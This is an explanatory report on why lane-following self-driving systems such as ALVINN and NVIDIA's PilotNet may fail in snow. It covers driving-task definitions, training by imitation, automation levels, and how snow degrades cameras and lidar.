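# Why self-driving cars that can follow a lane may fail on snowy roads and in other unfamiliar conditions

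## What lane-following is and what driving requires beyond it

Lane-following means keeping a car within its lane as the road bends. It does not include deciding where to go or responding to unusual events. Many cars on sale today can do it on a highway while a driver supervises. A neural network can learn it from a few dozen hours of recorded driving. A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, rather than from rules written by an engineer. A self-driving car must do much more than follow a lane, and winter weather is one of the conditions in which lane-following alone is not enough.

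A car may hold its lane on a dry highway for an hour without correction from the driver, then meet the same stretch of road under fresh snow the next morning. The snow hides the painted lines that lane-centring systems typically depend on. Other drivers follow the wheel tracks of earlier vehicles, which may straddle two lanes or drift towards the shoulder. Braking takes several times the distance it took the day before. Even if the car could keep to the exact middle of the painted lane, it would be dangerous to do so at the previous day's speed and following distance.

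### The parts of driving

Engineers use the term "dynamic driving task" for everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, uses Michon's 1985 division of driving into operational, tactical and strategic functions. Operational functions happen over milliseconds and include steering to stay in a lane. Tactical functions happen over seconds and include picking a lane, judging whether a gap in traffic is large enough, and overtaking. Strategic functions, such as planning the journey, are not part of the dynamic driving task. EU law on fully automated vehicles makes nearly the same distinction. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), operational functions cover the "micro-changes in steering, braking, and accelerating" that hold a lane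 position or a following distance, along with immediate reactions to avoid a crash. Tactical functions cover perceiving the surroundings, deciding on manoeuvres and choosing the proper speed.

Under both definitions, lane-following belongs to the fastest and narrowest layer. The fit is imperfect because a car must perceive a lane to follow it, and the European Commission counts perception as tactical. On a dry highway, that perception is unusually easy because painted lines mark the lane.

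For a car in snow, splitting the work by job is more useful than splitting it by timescale. Perceiving means finding the road, its edges and everything on it, including a lane whose lines may be hidden by snow. Predicting means working out what other road users are about to do, such as whether the driver ahead will soon leave the wheel tracks to reach an exit. Planning means choosing a path and a speed. In snow, the wheel tracks may be a better path than the lane, and the speed limit may be far too fast. Controlling the car means carrying out that plan through steering, braking and power, even though the same turn of the steering wheel may turn the car less on snow. The car must also be able to judge when to stop, because conditions can get so bad that no path or speed is safe.

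*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of rules for driver-assistance systems from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), includes most of these jobs in its legal description of "dynamic control". The description covers controlling the vehicle's motion, monitoring the road, responding to events in traffic, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. It does not include deciding that the weather is too bad to continue. In the cars these rules cover, that decision is mostly the driver's.

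### A chain of modules, or one network

Traditional self-driving cars use a separate piece of software for each job. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five stages: sensing, perception, prediction and decision-making, planning, and control. Suppose a lorry ahead slows down on the highway. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) collect raw data. The perception module turns the data into a short description, such as "one lorry, 60 metres ahead, same lane". The prediction module estimates that the lorry will keep slowing. The planning module picks a path and a lower speed, and the control module works out how hard to brake.

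Engineers like this arrangement because they can inspect the handovers. If the car brakes too late, they can check whether perception missed the lorry or planning reacted slowly. But the handovers also cause problems. Kapse points out that a mistake early in the chain, such as a misread traffic light, carries through to everything after it. A detector that passes on only a box and a label also discards context that a later module could have used. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning. On the snowy highway, a lane detector in such a car might report no lane at all, and the car's response would depend on whether an engineer had written a rule for that case.

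An end-to-end driving network replaces the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands or a path. An early example, the 1989 research system ALVINN, fed a camera image and laser range readings into a small three-layer network that output how sharply to turn. Engineers don't have to specify what a lane line is, because training adjusts the whole network at once to produce the right steering. According to Kapse, the drawback is that the cause of a bad decision is hard to trace. On the snowy highway, there is no "no lane found" message to look for. The simplest networks of this kind output a steering angle for any image, even a plain white field.

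That simplest sort of network also cannot choose a direction at a junction, because its only input is an image. The same image can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on where the passengers want to go. To get beyond lane-following, researchers added a command such as "turn left" as a further input. *CIL*, an example that *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes, maps an image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to an action.

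In practice the two designs now overlap. Guan and colleagues, who surveyed the research literature up to June 2026, found that many influential end-to-end systems keep inner stages that resemble modules, such as a map of the scene from above, a list of objects, and a forecast of which space other vehicles will occupy. UniAD, which they treat as a turning point, has parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all trained to improve the final plan. They define a system as end-to-end if training shapes its parts around the driving outcome, however many recognisable parts it has. Hybrid designs like those Kapse describes start from the modular approach, using learned networks for complex sensor data and conventional modules for deliberate, map-based decisions.

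It is harder to establish how commercial cars divide the work, and Guan and colleagues left out proprietary systems whose makers had published too little for a comparison. Choosing one design over the other does not solve the problem of snow, since Kapse reports that both modular and end-to-end systems perform poorly in unusual conditions.

### Learning from recorded driving, and testing the result

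Networks that drive end to end are trained mostly by imitation learning, in which a network learns to output what a human driver did, or should have done, in each recorded situation. If the road bends left in a recorded image and the driver turns the wheel by four degrees, training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its output for that image moves closer to four degrees. This is repeated for a very large number of images. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and collects rewards for good results. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes this as exploring and improving a way of driving from scratch. Guan and colleagues judge reinforcement learning to be the less dominant method in driving and see its main use as a supplement to imitation.

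A network trained by imitation learns only from its training distribution, which is the range of situations in its training data and how often each occurs. If the recordings contain forty hours of sunshine, one hour of rain and ten seconds of slush, the distribution includes slush, but the network will learn almost nothing from so little of it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. The car from the dry highway encounters one as soon as it snows. It would encounter another on an unlit road if all its training recordings were made in daytime. Some shift is unavoidable because, as Kapse puts it, covering every possible driving scenario during training is nearly impossible, but how much it worsens the driving varies.

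Researchers can test lane-following in an open loop or a closed loop. In an open-loop test, they play back recorded driving and compare the network's output with what the human did, but the output doesn't steer the car. Suppose the driver steered four degrees left and the network outputs three. The researchers log an error of one degree, and the next image still comes from the recording, taken from the human driver's good position in the lane. In a closed-loop test, the network's output steers a real or simulated car. The car would run slightly wide, the next image would show the road from a little too far to the right, and the network would have to steer from the position its own error had put it in.

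*A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) associates closed-loop evaluation with simulators. Guan and colleagues also count tests of real cars on real roads, which seems the better usage, because a test is closed-loop whenever the system's output affects what it sees next. They acknowledge that open-loop tests are easy to repeat and to run at scale, but warn that the usual open-loop scores often miss whether a car avoids collisions, makes progress along its route or recovers from its own mistakes. A report that a network "drives well" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test it passed.

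### Driver assistance, driverless operation and the operational design domain

Whether the human or the car has to handle snow depends on the kind of automation in the car. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE, sets out the usual scale. Its six levels range from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation), according to the roles that the human, the driving automation and the rest of the vehicle play.

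At Levels 1 and 2, a human must supervise at all times. A Level 1 feature handles steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both. *Levels of automation*, a guide from the industry association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the Level 2 example of a traffic-jam feature that combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Both levels are driver assistance in the ordinary sense, although SAE uses that term only for Level 1.

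From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole dynamic driving task while it is engaged. A Level 3 system may still prompt a human to take over, and it relies on that person responding. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces an older wording, under which a Level 4 system must perform the driving task even if the human does not respond properly. Level 5 extends this to every road and all weather that a human driver could handle. Driverless operation, with nobody in the car responsible for taking over, therefore starts at Level 4.

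SAE assigns levels by the roles the design expects the driver and the system to play, not by how well the system performs, though people often read them as marks for skill. A lane-following feature that needs supervision is Level 2, however many dry kilometres it covers without a correction. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels apply to features rather than whole vehicles, since a feature may be switched off or unavailable at times.

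UNECE's regulation on driver assistance states that the driver always remains responsible and that the system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions. The driver therefore has to notice when it starts to snow. The regulation also warns that the better a system works, the more drivers tend to trust it and the less closely they supervise it. An hour of faultless lane-following on a dry road can build this trust.

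A driverless car has no person to take over, so its makers have to state where and when it can drive. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. One company might choose the streets of a single city, at up to 70 km/h, in rain but not in snow. Within that domain, UNECE expects an automated driving system to manage every reasonably foreseeable situation without further input from a driver. That expectation does not apply outside the domain. A driverless car that stays in the depot during a snowstorm has therefore not failed, and a company can reasonably call its service safe even if it does not operate in January.

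Snow can begin mid-trip. The car then has to detect that it is leaving its operational design domain and reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state a system brings the car to when it cannot continue safely. NHTSA (2025), the US road-safety agency, proposed a programme in January 2025 that would require applicants to completely specify the operational design domain and describe the circumstances that trigger each minimal risk condition.

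### What a good hour on a dry road leaves untested

A new global regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The hour on the dry highway showed, more specifically, that the car could find a well-marked lane and steer accurately enough to stay in it on a surface with plenty of grip. Because its own steering determined where it went, the car also had to correct its own small errors, which an open-loop score could not have shown.

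The same hour gives little evidence of how well the car predicts other drivers, because very little depends on those predictions in steady traffic. If the person behind the wheel set the speed, the hour doesn't show whether the car can choose one. It also doesn't show whether the car can judge when to stop, since no reason to stop came up. Even the cues the car uses to follow the lane are unclear. A network that relies only on the painted lines would steer much like one that also uses barriers, road edges and the traffic ahead, and on a clear day a passenger couldn't tell which was driving.

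Snow can make a lane-following car fail in two separate ways. It can remove the conditions that let the car follow a lane, and driving in it can require skills that lane-following never used. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. For example, a car that finds the buried lane perfectly can still approach a bend too fast. Guan and colleagues treat lane-following by imitation as a settled matter for researchers, who now concentrate on long stretches of driving, distribution shift, interaction with other traffic, and rare but dangerous situations. To judge whether a lane-following car can handle a snowy highway, we need to know which driving skills it has shown, under which conditions, and how much of the rest must come from elsewhere.

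## How a network learns to follow a lane from a small amount of driving

Most cars that hold their lane today use software that finds the painted lines, works out where the middle of the lane is, and steers towards it. A network can instead learn to steer from recordings of human driving, without being programmed to carry out those steps or given labels that mark the painted lines.

### Steering by the painted lines

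Lane keeping assist steers a car back towards the middle of its lane. It came with 1.4% of US vehicles from model year 2015 and 86.3% from model year 2023, according to figures cited in *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Carmakers keep their versions secret, but *Advances in centerline estimation for autonomous lateral control* (Cudrano, Mentasti and colleagues, 2020) presents a complete research version of the line-based method.

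Their software starts with a camera image, and a small neural network picks out the pixels that belong to a painted line. A geometric correction then redraws those pixels as if from above, so that two lines that seem to meet at the horizon run side by side again. The software looks for each line right beside the car, where it almost has to be, and follows it forwards. It then fits a curve to the points it has collected:

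θ(s) = w₃s³ + w₂s² + w₁s + w₀

Here s is the distance along the line, θ is the direction in which the line points at that distance, and the four w values are the numbers that bring the curve closest to the points. On a straight road θ stays constant, so only w₀ matters. In a steady bend θ changes at a constant rate, which is w₁. The software then moves the points from both lines to the middle of the lane and fits one more curve, the centreline. The steering controller needs the car's distance from the centreline, its angle to the centreline, and the curvature of the road ahead. If the car is 30 centimetres left of the centreline and pointing slightly to the left, the controller steers gently to the right.

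Even this conventional method uses a neural network, but only to detect painted lane markings. Engineers chose the markings as the feature to detect and wrote the geometry that converts their positions into steering.

A system that follows lane lines can fail when a line is missing. Cudrano and colleagues search for a lost line near where it should be. They also keep points from earlier images and use the rotation of the wheels to work out where those points now lie. This can help a car cross a worn patch, but not follow a kilometre of buried markings, because the earlier images show the lane only a few dozen metres ahead.

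Production cars handle undetected lane markings in different ways. Kia's *Lane Following Assist* centres the car between two detected lines at up to 120 mph. If it recognises a vehicle ahead in the lane, it can steer by that vehicle instead, but only up to 45 mph. When it stops assisting, an indicator blinks and turns grey. Mazda's *System Operation* describes a system that goes on stand-by until it detects a line on at least one side. Honda's *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)* lists snowy and wet roads among the conditions in which the car may not detect the markings and so may not stay in the middle of the lane.

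In each case the driver has to take over, which works only if the driver knows the system has lost the lane. Yang and colleagues compared the lane status on the dashboards of 13 production models with the confidence of a separate camera system observing the same road, using about 11 hours of driving recorded in difficult conditions. By their estimate, the dashboard reported a lost lane in only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. When the separate system's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the dashboard never reported a problem in half of the cases. That share was 54% for Hyundai and 10% for the one Honda model in the sample, so better reporting is clearly possible. When the dashboard failed to report a problem and the driver was not steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both systems detected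 the lane.

These numbers are estimates, since nobody outside the companies can see what the car's own software detected. The estimated "hard to perceive" seconds very closely follow what the second camera system detected. If that system lost a lane that the car's own camera still detected, the study could count the dashboard as silent when it was correct.

These systems also fail for reasons other than losing the lines. For *OpenLKA*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) collected 389 hours of recordings from 62 production models, mostly in and around Tampa, Florida. An earlier version, *OpenLKA* (2025), attributes some failures to faint markings. It also describes cars that left their lane on sharp turns because the system could not apply enough steering force, and cars that went off course at merges and intersections.

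### ALVINN, from drawn roads to a human driver

In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) describes a network he built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a modified Chevrolet van. It had no line detector. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range finder image of 8 by 32 points, and one value recording whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The camera image used only the blue part of the signal because blue gave the strongest contrast between the road and everything else. The 1,217 input numbers fed 29 "hidden units", each of which computed a weighted sum of its inputs and passed on the result. The hidden units fed 45 output units, one for each direction from sharp left to sharp right, and the van took the direction with the highest output.

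The first ALVINN learned from 1,200 computer-drawn images of roads instead of real driving. Pomerleau thought it too much trouble to record roads in enough different conditions, so he wrote a program to draw them, with nearly 200 adjustable settings for things like road width, curvature and shadows. The trained network then steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. This was slower than walking, but the network was as accurate as the best conventional system at the university, which had taken months to program.

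The network became unreliable at a sharp curve when the drawn roads it trained on were less curved than the test road, and drawing roads with several lanes would have required a far more complicated program. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau therefore switched to training the network while a person drove the van. The camera image was the input, and the driver's current steering direction was the right answer. He also dropped the laser and shrank the network to 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, which left just under 5,000 connections to adjust.

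He saw two problems with training the network only to copy the driver. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training images would not include views from off-center positions, and the network would not learn to steer back. A long straight stretch would also produce hundreds of nearly identical images, and training on them would erase what the network had learned about curves, leaving it always steering straight ahead.

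To supply the missing examples of mistakes, he used software to shift each camera image sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, seven times to the left and seven to the right. The software moved nearby parts of the road more than distant parts to keep the perspective right. Each shifted image showed roughly what the camera would have seen if the van had been off-centre. The program then adjusted the steering direction to match. If the van appeared to be half a metre too far right, the correct direction became a little further left than the driver had steered.

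To stop the forgetting, the program kept a store of 200 examples and trained on all of them each time. Each new camera image added 15 examples, the original and 14 shifted copies, which replaced 15 old ones. Ten of the old ones were the examples the network already handled best, typically views of straight road. The other five were chosen at random, so that examples of occasional bad human steering would not stay in the store forever.

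The form of the answer helped too. Instead of asking for a single correct output unit, Pomerleau asked for a smooth hill of values around the correct direction:

x = e^(−d²/10)

In this formula, x is the value a unit should have and d is its distance from the correct direction, counted in units. A unit at the correct direction should have a value of 1, and a unit three places away should have a value of about 0.41. If the road moves slightly in the image, the hill of values moves slightly too, so the network never has to switch abruptly because of a tiny difference between two pictures.

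The network learned a road in about 50 rounds of this, which took around five minutes with a person driving at 4 mph. Each round used one new camera image, so the network learned from roughly 50 real pictures, which the shifting turned into 750 examples. It then drove parts of the road it had not been trained on, at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed.

This is limited evidence, because Pomerleau trained a separate network for each kind of road, such as a dirt track or a two-lane highway, and the longest drives were about half a mile. He also writes that the earlier network, trained on drawings, managed its 400-metre path in snow, rain and sunshine. That is the first example in this report of a trained network driving in snow, but it was on one short path, and he gives no count of runs or errors.

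Networks trained on multi-lane roads developed hidden units that detected painted lines. Those trained on single-lane roads without lines developed units that responded to the edges of the road and to road-shaped areas of similar brightness. The training procedure was the same in both cases, and the networks learned to use whatever predicted the driver's steering.

### NVIDIA's 72 hours

In the early 2000s, a small robot car called DAVE learned to drive from hours of human driving, but it averaged only about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA built a successor that used the same idea with a full-size car and much more computing power.

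The training data was video from three cameras fixed behind a car's windscreen, recorded together with the driver's steering. By late March 2016 the recordings totalled about 72 hours, mostly from central New Jersey, with some highway driving from other states. They covered day and night, and clear, cloudy, foggy, rainy and snowy weather.

The team then kept only the footage in which the driver was staying in a lane, and discarded lane changes and turns. They sampled the remaining video at ten frames per second, because neighbouring frames are so alike that a higher rate would have added very little. They also gave the network a larger share of curves than the roads had, to stop it from favouring driving straight ahead, a problem Pomerleau had also met. At ten frames per second, 72 hours of video would give about 2.6 million images, but the actual number was lower because some footage was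 discarded.

Each image needed a label, the correct answer for the network to learn. The team used 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the circle the car is driving along. A right-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres has the label 0.005, and the same bend to the left has −0.005. The value of 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right bends, whereas r becomes infinite on a straight road. Because the label describes the car's path rather than the angle of its steering wheel, it doesn't depend on the car's geometry.

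The network had about 250,000 adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. Five of its nine layers were convolutional, which means that they slide small pattern detectors across the whole image. A detector for a bright edge needs to be learned only once and then works everywhere in the picture, and this saves a great deal of training data. Three further layers combined the results into a single output, the proposed 1/r. Training adjusted the network to reduce the mean squared error:

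mean squared error = average of (network's 1/r − correct 1/r)²

Squaring the error makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones. It also makes the choice of footage important, because when similar images come with different labels, the output with the smallest squared error is the average of those labels. If half the drivers at a fork went left and half went right, the network would learn to aim between the two roads. Within a single lane there is nearly always one sensible direction, so averaging several drivers does no harm.

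Bojarski and colleagues simulated driving mistakes, as Pomerleau had, but with better equipment. The left and right cameras recorded real views from off-centre positions. For other positions, and for views with the car pointing in the wrong direction, software warped the image from the nearest camera. The warping treated the ground as flat, so it distorted anything that stood up from it, such as poles and other cars. They labelled each altered image with the steering that would return the car to the desired position and direction within two seconds. At 72 km/h the car travels 40 metres in that time, so the correction is gentle. The team drew the sizes of the shifts and rotations at random, with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers.

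The rotations mattered as much as the shifts. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a later history of the project, describes a test of an early network on a small wheeled robot on a bicycle path. The robot kept to the path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. Its network had been trained on images shifted to simulate being in the wrong place, but not on images rotated to simulate pointing the wrong way. After the team added rotated images, the robot could follow the path. Without this kind of training, small steering errors can accumulate until the car leaves the road.

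### What "98% autonomous" meant

Before road tests, the NVIDIA team put each network through a simulator made from about three hours of recorded video. The simulator warped every frame to show what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering, so this was a closed-loop test. When the simulated car was more than one metre from the middle of the lane, the program counted an intervention and put the car back. The score was:

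autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) ÷ elapsed time in seconds) × 100

The six seconds are an assumption about how long a real driver would need to take over, re-centre the car and switch the system on again. In Bojarski and colleagues' example, 10 interventions in 600 seconds count as 60 seconds of lost autonomy, so the autonomy is 90%, even though the driver has to take the wheel once a minute on average.

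In road tests, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive from the team's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each interruption lasted six seconds, that would mean one roughly every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane highway, without any intervention. The network only steered, and according to the 2020 history, the car's adaptive cruise control managed the speed.

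The recordings included snow, but Bojarski and colleagues conclude only that the car could operate in "sunny, cloudy, and rainy conditions", and they give no results by weather. They may not have tested in snow, or they may have tested and been unhappy with the result. Either way, the 98% figure is not evidence of how well the car drives in snow.

Steering alone could teach the network what a road looks like, without anyone marking the road's edges for it. Its early layers clearly traced the outline of an unpaved road in one picture, but produced mostly noise when given a picture of a forest with no road.

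### PilotNet up to 2020

NVIDIA renamed the system PilotNet and kept developing it. The group's main measure became the mean distance between failures, which is how far the car drives on average before a human has to take control to avoid danger. Early versions, trained on a few hours of driving, averaged about 10 km in the centre lane of the Garden State Parkway. By mid-2020 the system averaged about 500 km, using a single front camera and no lidar, radar or maps. At that rate, someone who commutes 50 km a day by highway would have to take over about once every ten days.

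The 500 km figure applies to divided highways, and Bojarski and colleagues exclude the places where highways split or merge. Lane keeping in production cars tends to fail in those same places. Their longest reported drive, from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, covered about 1,300 km with one highway intervention, including some heavy rain and darkness.

A few dozen hours of driving were enough to reach 10 km between failures, but the fifty-fold improvement to 500 km took far more data and changes to the training. NVIDIA sent out a fleet of cars in the US, Japan and Europe, and by 2020 PilotNet was training on millions of frames for about two weeks at a time. NVIDIA also changed the network to give it a sharper view of the distant road, which raised the distance between failures by about 50% in simulation. Human labellers marked the edges of the lane, and the middle of that lane replaced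 the driver's own path as the correct answer, partly because earlier networks had learned to exploit distortions in the warped images. The group found that even a handful of wrongly labelled clips could cause unexpected failures.

PilotNet's output also changed from a steering command to a path of 100 points, one metre apart, which a separate controller steered the car along. Bojarski and colleagues explain that the same steering angle can lead to different paths, depending on the car, the slope of the road and the condition of its surface. The controller now has to allow for these differences instead of the network.

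PilotNet already kept closer to the middle of the lane than people do. The group defined precision by how far the car typically strays from the middle. PilotNet's 80%, measured in simulation, corresponds to about 20 centimetres, and the human figure of 66% to about 34. Good drivers don't try very hard to stay in the exact middle, and on many roads they shouldn't, so few people would conclude from these figures that PilotNet was the better driver.

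### What the network used to steer

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues used saliency maps to find out which parts of an image determined the steering. A saliency map highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to a network's output. They averaged the activity in each layer, enlarged the result from the top layer to the size of the layer below, and multiplied the two. They repeated this layer by layer down to the original image, which left only the regions that were active in every layer.

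On marked roads, the maps highlighted the lane lines and the bottoms of other cars, but not a crosswalk. On a street without lines, they highlighted the parked cars, which marked the side of the road. On another road, they highlighted the edge of the grass.

A highlighted region might still be irrelevant to the steering, so the team tested the maps by moving only the highlighted regions sideways and running the network on the altered image. The steering changed nearly as much as when they moved the entire image, and much less when they moved only the background. They had first widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels, so some of the surroundings moved too, but the difference is large enough to be convincing.

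This is encouraging for a car that can't see the painted lines, because grass and parked cars can stand in for them. But because the test moved all the highlighted regions together, it is weaker evidence about which cue the network would follow if two of them disagreed, such as a faint line pointing one way and fresh wheel tracks pointing another.

The 2020 history includes a photograph of a snowy road in New Jersey, taken in 2018, with PilotNet's chosen path drawn over it. Bojarski and colleagues write that the system did "a credible job" there and that the road would have been extremely hard to handle with hand-written rules. NVIDIA's *Researching and Developing an Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Following System* adds that snow obscured the lane markings and that the car had no map. So a learned system can follow at least one road without visible lines. Nobody reports how far or how fast it drove,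 or how often the safety driver stepped in, and no other system was tested on the same road for comparison. Snow was also not entirely new to the project, which had recorded some by 2016. A year before the snow drive, PilotNet had needed retraining at a trade show in Las Vegas after the sun came out.

These figures all come from older systems. Guan and colleagues describe how, in research, larger networks such as UniAD, which plan a path around other road users, have replaced networks that turn a single camera image into a steering command. PilotNet had begun to move in that direction by 2020, when it offered seven possible paths, including lane changes and exits, for a navigation system to choose from. NVIDIA presented PilotNet as one component for larger systems, not as a complete driver. Ordinary lane keeping assist has changed less, and as of October 2026, Yang and colleagues still describe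 it as dependent on a camera's view of the lane.

### Why so little data is enough

A network can learn to steer from 72 hours of driving, or five minutes in ALVINN's case, because the task is much smaller than driving as a whole, which people usually take many hours of lessons to learn. The 2016 network had to produce one number per image, and for most images that number was close to zero. The team had also removed footage in which the driver did anything other than stay in a lane.

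Roads are also repetitive. Engineers build them to standard widths with smooth bends, and paint them in much the same way everywhere, so one gentle left-hand curve on a highway is good practice for thousands of others. An hour of driving recorded at ten frames per second contains 36,000 images, and no one has to label them by hand if the driver's steering is used as the correct answer for each. An hour of highway may contain very few different situations, but this matters little for lane-following.

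The network can follow a lane smoothly even if each of its steering commands is slightly wrong. NVIDIA's 2016 system processed 30 images a second, so it could correct a small error almost at once. This only works because training on shifted and rotated images had taught it how to steer back when the car was off-centre.

The network can learn from few examples because, on a clear day, almost every image contains several cues to where the road goes, such as the lane lines, the kerb, the grass and parked cars. Fresh snow can hide most of these cues at once.

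## How snow affects the sensors, and how a car can find a covered road

Falling snow, snow on the ground and snow on the sensors all interfere with a car's ability to sense its surroundings. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) describes all three problems in its winter recordings from Waterloo, Ontario, but does not offer solutions.

It contains 75 drives, recorded over three days, that other researchers can use to test their remedies. Software can remove some of the snowflakes from a lidar scan but can't clear ice from a lens, so the two problems need different remedies.

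### What a camera loses

On dry asphalt, a camera can pick out a lane line because bright paint lies next to a dark surface. A dusting of snow brightens the asphalt too, and a few centimetres cover the paint altogether. Falling snow also reduces the contrast of everything further away, because the flakes scatter light out of the path to the camera and scatter other light into it:

C = C₀e^(−αd)

Here C₀ is the contrast between an object and its background seen from close up, C is the contrast that reaches the camera from distance d, and α is how strongly the snow scatters light per metre. If α is 0.01, which roughly fits snow that limits visibility to 300 or 400 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 61% of its contrast and one 150 metres ahead keeps 22%.

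Snow also affects the camera's exposure. A camera that adjusts to a sunlit white field records dark objects with little detail, and low winter sun on an icy road can wash out part of the image. At night, the headlights light up the flakes just in front of the car. Part of the image usually remains usable in these conditions, but slush on the lens may block it completely.

*RAF* (2026) uses K-Radar, a set of 58 real driving sequences recorded with a camera, lidar and radar. It sorts them by how much of the camera image was blocked rather than by the weather. The image was clear in 21 sequences and partly blocked in 28. In the other nine, snow, rain or fog hid the whole image. K-Radar deliberately includes bad weather, so nine in 58 is not the share to expect in an ordinary winter.

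Researchers have relatively few images of snowy roads. ACDC, a standard collection for testing cameras in bad conditions, has 4,006 street images spread evenly over night, fog, rain and snow, according to *ICM* (2026), so only about 1,000 show snow. Its labels mark what each pixel belongs to, such as road or car. Snow is even scarcer in lane-detection datasets. *SnowyLane* (2025) reports that two commonly used ones, TuSimple and CULane, have no snowy weather, and that others have a few images of falling snow but no snow-covered roads. These datasets can't be used to measure how much worse a lane detector gets once snow covers the lines, which is the loss that matters most for lane-following. SnowyLane works out the lane from roadside infrastructure that stands above the snow, though its data are computer-generated.

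### What a lidar loses

Whether a lidar detects an object depends on how much of its laser pulse comes back, which a simplified range equation describes:

P = Kρe^(−2αR) ÷ R²

P is the power of the echo, K is a constant for the sensor, ρ is the share of light that the object reflects, and R is its distance. α is again the scattering per metre, and the 2 accounts for the pulse crossing the snow twice. In clear air, an object at 100 metres returns a quarter as much light as the same object at 50 metres. When α is 0.01, it returns about 9% as much. Dark, distant objects return the least light, so they are the first the sensor misses.

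The flakes also reflect light back to the lidar. Because of the R² in the equation, a flake three metres away can return more light than a dark car 80 metres away, and the lidar records a point in mid-air. A braking system that mistook a cluster of these points for an obstacle would stop the car unnecessarily.

Yang and Bos (2026) measured how common these points are in *Beyond the Snowflakes*. They used recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where snowfall is very heavy, and from the Canadian dataset CADC. Flakes made up about 9% of the points in an average Michigan scan and 28% in the worst one. In the Canadian scans, the average was just under 7%.

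### Removing the flakes

Yang and Bos identified the flakes with two filters in sequence. The first, dynamic statistical outlier removal (DSOR), detects isolated points, which are usually flakes because points on a wall or a car have close neighbours.

For every point, DSOR finds a fixed number of nearest neighbours and averages the distances to them. It then takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of those averages over the whole scan, and calculates a base threshold, μ + sσ, where s is a setting. A single threshold would be unfair to distant objects, because laser beams spread apart. The lidar in the Michigan recordings has about half a degree between one row of beams and the next, so neighbouring rows are 9 centimetres apart on a wall 10 metres away and 45 centimetres apart at 50 metres. DSOR therefore scales the threshold with distance:

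threshold at distance d = r × d × (μ + sσ)

If the base threshold is 0.4 metres and the setting r is 0.05 per metre, a point 10 metres from the sensor counts as an outlier when its neighbours are on average more than 20 centimetres from it. At 40 metres, the limit is 80 centimetres.

The second filter, low-intensity outlier removal, checks the strength of each echo, since snowflakes tend to return weak ones. A lone point with a strong echo is more likely to be part of a signpost than a snowflake.

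The filter can mistake flakes in a dense flurry for solid objects because they have close neighbours, and it can remove a distant pedestrian who returns only a few points. Newer methods train a neural network to do the filtering. To test how well these methods work, researchers need scans in which someone has labelled each flake. *LiSnowNet* (2022) reports only 1,828 such scans in the original Michigan dataset, compared with 32,754 unlabelled ones in CADC.

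### How much detection suffers

Yang and Bos cite an earlier evaluation in which vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow. That evaluation merged recordings from several datasets with different lidars, so differences between the sensors may have caused some of the drop.

In their own tests on Michigan data, however, all five lidar detectors did better as the snowfall got heavier. The detectors had trained only on clear-weather recordings from another dataset, KITTI. They ran them on 4,100 frames containing about 30,000 labelled cars and scored them by average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the cars and raises fewer false alarms. The trend also appeared in the Canadian data, less smoothly, with detectors that had received further training on half of that data.

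The flakes themselves reduced average precision. When Yang and Bos filtered them out, it rose by an average of 6.72% on the Michigan data but hardly changed on the Canadian data. However, cars in heavier snow also returned more lidar points, which outweighed the effect of the flakes. The likely reason for the extra points is snow on the cars. Clean paint acts partly like a mirror, so a pulse that hits it at a shallow angle bounces away from the sensor, whereas snow scatters light in all directions and sends some of it back. A layer of snow also makes the car slightly bigger.

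Yang and Bos compared light snow with heavy snow, but neither with clear weather, and they looked only at cars, so their result doesn't show that heavy snow is good for a self-driving car. Whether pedestrians also become easier to detect is an open question, since they don't usually stand still long enough for a thick layer of snow to build up on them. The result does show that a "heavy snow" score depends partly on what happened to be in front of the sensor.

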